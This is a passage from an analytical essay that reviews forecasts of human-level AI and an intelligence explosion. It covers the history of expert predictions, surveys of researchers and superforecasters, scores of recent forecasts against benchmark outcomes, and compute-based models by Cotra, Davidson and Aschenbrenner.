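They also removed some entries because of how the collectors had chosen them. One group had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The original dataset included the "within 70 years" answers as forecasts of 70 years and ignored the others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives another example, in which the dataset counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction but not Kapor's.

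AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each forecast instead of one. The first was the earliest year by which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. The second was the latest year at which it implied that AI was less likely than not to exist. A statement such as "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, a few years later than the 2030 that Armstrong's coding gave. The 2037 median may be too late, because someone who privately expects AI by 2030 but says only that it will exist by 2060 counts as a forecast of 2060.

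Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Futurists gave 2030 and everyone else 2101, but each of those groups had only six members. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations for the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers:

- AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, as people usually are.
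- They may know more than other AI researchers, because they are closer to the work.
- People who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to join the field.

Grace found that the shape of the data fitted all three explanations. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concluded from the third that experts' forecasts were probably decades too early.

People who volunteer a forecast may also differ from those who answer a survey. A surprising date gives someone more reason to write a book and a publisher more reason to print it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were later in about half the cases, typically by no more than about a decade. This selection therefore seems to matter, but it does not explain most of the disagreement.

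The dataset also contained only a small part of the predictions people had made. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including answers to surveys. The people in the dataset did not all predict the same event, and the dates of the different events could be decades apart. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that the researcher Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as humans, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson, asked the same question, preferred to predict when AI could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

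Very few of the forecasts concerned self-improvement. AI Impacts also compiled a list of 21 detailed analyses published between 1970 and 2015. In its summaries, only Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation uses a model of recursive improvement, in which the hardware improves. The studies that checked past forecasts therefore tested when people expected human-level AI, not whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

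### How common the early optimism was

Many people believed that AI researchers had repeatedly promised human-level machines, and that forecasts made in the 2010s should therefore be trusted less. In 2016 Muehlhauser examined this belief for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder considering grants on the risks of AI. He read several histories of the field and traced many forecasts to their original sources.

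He found one period of excessive optimism, from 1956 to about 1973. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, and leading researchers warned at the time that expectations were too high. They coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, before the boom ended.

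Muehlhauser also thought that later writers had exaggerated some of the early forecasts. His defence of Simon is weaker than his case against the Minsky quotation in *Life*. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, so this doesn't rescue Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, which was badly wrong.

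Other early forecasts were more cautious. The median answer in the 1972 survey of computer scientists was fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005, although the survey offered no choices between twenty and fifty years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". John Pierce of Bell Labs debated Minsky and the AI pioneer John McCarthy in 1961 and was not persuaded. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see the bets settled.

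The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most detailed critic. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser found that he was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They thought the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting would have looked like the most reliable forecast available because it came from the leading experts, but Dreyfus, an outsider, was right. Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s, so his success is not evidence against later systems that learn from data.

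Muehlhauser thought he might well have accepted the optimists' forecasts himself after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admitted that he could not know this.

He also warned against reading much into the collected forecasts. Of the 65 in AI Impacts' version, 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. Someone searching other social circles might have found quite different dates.

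### Whether early failures discredit later forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala's collection included 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed. These had predicted AI about as many years ahead as the other forecasts did, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors.

This inference has two problems. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, however good the forecasters were. The 15 failures are also far from independent, because they all concern the same event. If AI proves harder than people thought in 1960, all the forecasts from 1960 will fail together.

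AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed forecasts tend to be shorter than the whole set even when people's forecasting habits haven't changed. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, 33 of the 90 predicted dates have passed, 21 of them from ten-year forecasts, 11 from twenty-year forecasts and one from a thirty-year forecast. If failed forecasts instead look just like the whole set, people's habits have probably changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

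AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, with differences small enough to be due to chance. But all six forecasts made before 1980 put it closer than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Always predicting AI the same number of years away suggests that forecasters are not learning much from events, but it can also be reasonable. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always name a median date twenty years ahead. In 2013 Fallenstein and Mennen instead proposed a model in which the wait depends on how long people have already been trying. After about 60 years of AI research, it gave a median of about 60 more until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent, which now looks much too long.

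Progress by 2026 has also made the cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years look better. In 2010, such a forecast meant human-level AI between 2025 and 2035. AI does not yet match people across all mental work, but a date in that range is now quite plausible. The same forecast made in 1960 meant 1975 to 1985, which was far too early. If the 2010 forecasts turn out to be right, this will be only weak evidence of skill, because someone who predicts "twenty years" in every decade will eventually be right.

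More specific forecasts offer a better test. In 2007 the AGI researcher Peter Voss expected human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five, and he was wrong. In 2009 Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, gave an expected date of 2028, which is still possible. He based it on what neuroscientists and AI researchers had achieved and what they still had to do.

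The advice to discount AGI researchers' forecasts as too optimistic has held up poorly so far. Their median of 2033 will be closer than the other AI researchers' median of 2051 if human-level AI arrives before 2042. The heads of AI companies, who may be even more selected for optimism, have been too optimistic but also "among the most right about recent progress", according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. As AI Impacts argued, people may well have joined the field because they expected AI soon. But in 2015 AI Impacts could measure only how far the groups disagreed, not which group was wrong.

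## Surveys of researchers and forecasters, 2006 to 2026

Surveys avoid some of the selection problems of older lists of predictions, because the organisers decide whom to ask and everyone answers the same question. The results still depend heavily on who is asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects several early conference polls that show this. In 2006, at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference gave median dates of 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. At a 2011 conference, 35 people gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI.

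### The four groups of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom then ran their own, larger survey. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty years.

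| Group | Replies | 50% date | 90% date | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
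| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Participants in the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies and pulled the overall medians towards their own. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts, and that people who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. Thorstad cites the dates these 29 gave. They gave only even odds of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, so the overall figure of 75% overstates how far the leading researchers agreed with Good.

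All four groups thought a takeoff of two years or less was unlikely. The 90% dates exclude 28 people, about one in six, who chose "never" for that level of confidence.

People who thought the subject was foolish may also have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of the three respondents were from the group of most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than that group's median. Three answers are too few to rule out a bias.

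The respondents also chose the research approaches they thought would contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the approach behind the leading systems of 2026.

### Katja Grace's surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first. The team wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, which made people with strong views less likely to be overrepresented. A comparison with 399 researchers who had not replied found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country.

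Grace's team kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but set a much higher standard. Unaided machines had to be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group answered a similar question about when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
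|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates for tasks barely moved in six years and then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a separate 2019 survey that also put the 50% date at 2060. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also widened the 2023 sample from two publication venues to six, but found that this made no notable difference to the answers. The 2023 survey's response rate was 15%. AI Impacts summed up the fourth survey in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

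The two columns of dates describe nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet the dates in the second column are 69 to 104 years later than those in the first. Before estimating a date for full automation, people asked about occupations had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant, though Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap.

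The question format also changes the answer. Half the respondents estimated the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the 50% date for machines doing every task was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the published dates combine the two. The 13-year shift between surveys is still real, because even 34 years was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

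The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people give human-level AI a 90%, a 40% and a 35% chance of arriving by 2040. Their average is 55%, so the combined 50% date falls before 2040, but the middle person's own 50% date falls after 2040. The curves Grace's team used also eventually rise to 100%, so they cannot represent the view that human-level AI may never arrive.

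Surveyed researchers have expected the automation of AI research to come late, whereas the usual account of an intelligence explosion has it happening fairly early. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to beat people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of their own job much later. The median was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. In 2023, when respondents named a job that might be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics. If they were right, AI could start repeatedly improving itself only after it had taken over most other work. The opposite order now looks more likely, since AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

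### What researchers said about self-improvement

Each of these surveys also contained three questions about an intelligence explosion, and each participant answered one of them. The most direct presented an argument in two steps:

1. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI.
2. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

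Respondents then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The other two questions were about the speed of global technological progress after high-level machine intelligence, and how soon AI would become vastly better than humans. About 210 to 390 people answered each question in each survey.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
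| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These medians for what would follow high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though recent progress led researchers to move their date for its arrival by 13 years. Individual answers varied widely. In 2016 a quarter of respondents put the chance of explosive progress within two years at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 5% or less.

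An even chance that the argument is "broadly correct" is weaker support for Good than it may seem. In the argument's wording, the loop only "could" have this effect, so a respondent might accept the possibility while thinking it unlikely. The argument also concerns technology in general, so someone who expects AI to improve itself quickly might still reject it because they expect factories and clinical trials to hold everything else back. The threshold is ambiguous. If speed means the amount of progress made each year, ordinary exponential growth of 58% a year makes progress ten times as fast after five years, so a respondent could agree without believing that r exceeds 1 in the growth equation.

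Field and colleagues' 2025 interviews used another definition, in which each AI develops a better successor "faster and better than the last time", eventually without human help. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. As with the older predictions by AGI researchers, the company staff may know more, or may have joined because they already expected such growth. Twenty of the 25 interviewees nevertheless named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

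The survey questions about dates assume that science continues without major disruption, but many researchers now want to slow AI down. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, so the two results do not measure a trend precisely.

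### Trained forecasters

AI researchers understand the technology but have no unusual skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, therefore compares them with "superforecasters". Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and others through a public forecasting site. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, most of which resolve quickly.

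In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* For four months, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about catastrophic risks, including when advanced AI would arrive, and tried to persuade one another. In a smaller pilot study, the institute and METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from various hypothetical results on tests of AI research ability (METR, 2025). Significant disagreement remained about how to interpret such tests. Some people thought automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

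The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The definition had two conditions:

- A commercially available AI system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
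- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that this event had happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

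People often quote 2050 without the assumption behind it. Combining the experts' median answers gives only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. That date is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023 for a much harder milestone, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The results therefore still depend on who answers and how the question is worded as much as they did in 2016.

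Requiring the system to be commercially available could also delay the panel's date. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of their systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Ten mentioned limited computing power as a reason, because a company cannot use the same chips to serve customers and to speed up its own research. An intelligence explosion could then be well under way inside a company before the panel had a commercial system to vote on.

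This round had no question about the date of an intelligence explosion. The closest question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts.

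Following the same people in this way avoids a problem with public forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where anyone can join or leave. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* warns that a combined forecast may move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Who has been right

For several years, the forecasts in the 2016 survey seemed accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts for 32 specific abilities with what had happened by 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. AI began writing school essays in 2022, four years before the forecast date, but it still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds.

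Forecasts have mostly underestimated more recent progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the institute's panel. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

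| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in skilled human time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
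| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most of the panel on the first two measures, so the typical panellist missed by even more. The largest error is in the last row, which comes from the December 2024 survey of researchers. The survey's example was one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. He had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

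In September 2025 the institute also reported, from its own checks, that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three established benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. That winter it designed a survey around the idea that AI might speed up its own development, and published the results as *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. A reader noted that the score meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

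Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI called the forecast of 60% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, fairly close, but later raised the result to 72.6%. The AI Futures Project, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, summed up the 2025 forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd expected for 2026, so the panel could have been less cautious given the information available at the time.

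The ranking of the groups may not last either. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Both groups expected AI to complete tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

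### What these scores imply for an intelligence explosion

The misses are a good reason to think that surveys have put human-level AI too late. They also mean that the panel's spring 2026 dates deserve less weight than forecasts made with later evidence, such as the revisions that several named forecasters published in November. The misses are much weaker evidence about takeoff. Benchmark scores show what a model can do, which bears on the first of the four claims in a dated forecast and partly on the second. The third and fourth depend on whether each improvement makes the next one easier, and for how long. Progress that later fizzles can look almost identical at first to progress that later explodes, so a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about which will happen.

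The six errors in the table are not independent. Todd traces many of his own to a single misjudgement. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who expected the faster trend to last would have scored well on nearly everything. Company leaders scored well in this period, but forecasters with the same optimism would have done terribly in the 1960s.

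Revenue is an even less direct guide, because it depends on prices and on how many people buy a product. Revenue growth might slow during an intelligence explosion. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that $100,000 of computing could be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, and a company that believed this would have a reason to move chips from paying customers to research. Revenue could also rise sharply without any self-improvement, because businesses were adopting existing models.

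The best evidence that benchmark scores can predict success at real research comes from mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but AI solved hundreds of open problems soon after it mastered FrontierMath. AI research may be harder to speed up than mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing an idea for a better model may require a long and expensive training run.

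Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which matters for forecasts of explosive technological progress. Todd found no such effects by October 2026. The institute hopes to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions such as the programming test and find out what else they believe. If they expect an intelligence explosion more often than the others do, that would be some evidence for it, but one or two years of accurate forecasts cannot show that they are right about an event that has never happened.

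## Forecasts from training compute, 2020 to 2024

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when a computer would be fast enough to run a program equal to the human brain. But somebody also has to train the program, and training a large neural network takes far more computing than running it for an hour or a day. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore based her forecast on the computing needed for training. She estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A computer of that speed would need almost a trillion years to perform the 3 × 10^34 operations in her central estimate for training.

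Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Muehlhauser had examined past forecasts. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She imagined it making the economy grow about ten times as fast. She first estimated how much compute training such a system would take with the algorithms of 2020, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

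### How much compute training might take

For most of her estimates, Cotra used this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before the training process can tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.
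- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.
- K × P^α is the number of training examples. From experience with existing networks, she set K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8.

Cotra gave the example of a model that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion parameters, 10^11 operations per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. The model would need 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 65 billion, hours of play, which would take roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. On an optimistic estimate, a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, so the training would cost over $200 million, and Cotra was not surprised that nobody had done it.

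For transformative AI, she assumed 10^16 operations per subjective second and about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She was most uncertain about the horizon length. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that can learn new skills as efficiently as people do may have to be trained with much slower feedback, because evolution took a generation to test each change to the brain. People could speed up the feedback by rewarding promising early steps or breaking long tasks into short ones. She therefore used three ranges for the horizon length. She also added three other "anchors" from biology.

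| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
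| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The evolution figure is the product of 10^16 seconds and 10^25 operations a second. Cotra got that rate by assuming a constant population of 10^21 animals, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm.

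The lifetime calculation gives only 10^24 operations. She multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more examples than children do. She then argued that if very low requirements were enough for transformative AI, somebody would probably have built it, because companies could already afford them. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with 10^23 operations for about $1 million. She ruled out anything lower and partly discounted values up to 10^27, which raised the lifetime median to 10^28.

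### From compute to a date

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarised Cotra's assumptions about what developers could afford:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, until it has risen about a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

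A simplified example shows how these trends lead to a date. It uses the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 operations and assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Algorithms double in efficiency every two years from 2020, up to a thousandfold gain. Spending grows by only 3% a year once it reaches $200 billion. The last column, effective compute, is the product of the other three.

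| Year | Spending on the largest run | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 5.7 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 32 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 181 | 4 × 10^31 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2046 | $237 billion | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^34 |

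Effective compute reaches the requirement at about the end of 2045. Until 2040, each extra factor of ten takes about two and a half years. After that, it takes seven or eight years, because algorithms have reached their limit and spending is almost flat. An error in the requirement therefore shifts the forecast date much more if the requirement is high.

Cotra's calculation across all the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She rounded the median to 2050.

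In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she now had a less demanding kind of AI in mind. She had previously pictured AI that could do almost all the work of remote employees, especially scientists. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems would soon help to build the rest. Her original calculation did not include that feedback.

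### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" meant that businesses could profitably make the change within a year if they gave it priority.

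His simulation repeats the following steps:

1. Multiply the efficiency of algorithms, the computing power per dollar and the spending on the largest training run to get that run's effective compute.
2. Use the result to work out what share of tasks AI can perform.
3. Add the AI's work to human research on software and chips, and to the wider economy that pays for them.
4. Calculate how much algorithms, chips and spending improve as a result, and start again.

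If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so research output at least doubles. Output may rise further because AI can do much more of its half, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. If AI performs a share x of the tasks, Davidson's best guess is that output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by 4 to 64. This is why progress in the simulation speeds up so much towards the end. The time algorithms take to double in efficiency falls from about 2.9 years, ten years before full automation, to about ten weeks, one year before it.

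These were his main inputs:

- With 2020 algorithms, automating 20% of tasks takes a training run of 10^32 operations, and automating all of them takes 10^36.
- Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors see its potential. Spending on chip research then grows by 17% a year, and spending on software research by 25%.
- Each doubling of total past spending on chip research brings about five doublings in computing power per dollar. For software, each doubling of spending brings about 1.25 doublings in efficiency.
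- World spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the largest run's share of the world's chips triples each year until it reaches a limit.

The ten-thousandfold gap between 10^32 and 10^36 is one of the most important inputs, and the evidence for it is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 10^5. Extrapolating from the relationship between brain size and IQ gives only 10^2. He considered anything from 10 to 10^8 plausible.

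| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate without AI's help in research | 8 years |
| Full model without AI's help | 12 years |
| Full model with AI's help | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

80% of the simulation results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson then adjusted for things he had left out, such as delays in putting AI to use and possible sudden jumps in ability. His own median was still three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

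The simulations put full automation in 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method did with the same assumptions about training requirements. They also showed that, if the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because partly capable AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

Davidson's takeoff forecast is hard to score because nobody measures what share of tasks AI could automate. He estimates that AI able to automate 20% of them could readily add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

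### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which compared future AI with recent AI instead of with brains. Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing about threefold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, was growing roughly tenfold a year.

By his account, four years of such growth had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschool child, with GPT-2 in 2019, to that of a bright high-school student, with GPT-4 in 2023. He expected a similar jump over the next four years, with additional gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and more time to think. He concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run millions of automated researchers, which might make a decade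 of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

The growth rates are the better-supported part of the argument. The comparison of models with schoolchildren is much less precise, since GPT-4 knew far more than any student but could not reliably finish a long piece of work. Equal increases in compute also may not produce equal increases in ability. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that automated researchers would compete for the compute to run experiments, but thought they would use it much more efficiently than people do. Both of his dates are still in the future as of December 2026.

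### Assumed and measured growth

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) collects recent estimates of these trends. The table compares the estimates with Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025.

| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Spending | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 1.9-fold | 4-fold |
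| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold | 3-fold to 6-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold to 2.6-fold | About 10-fold |
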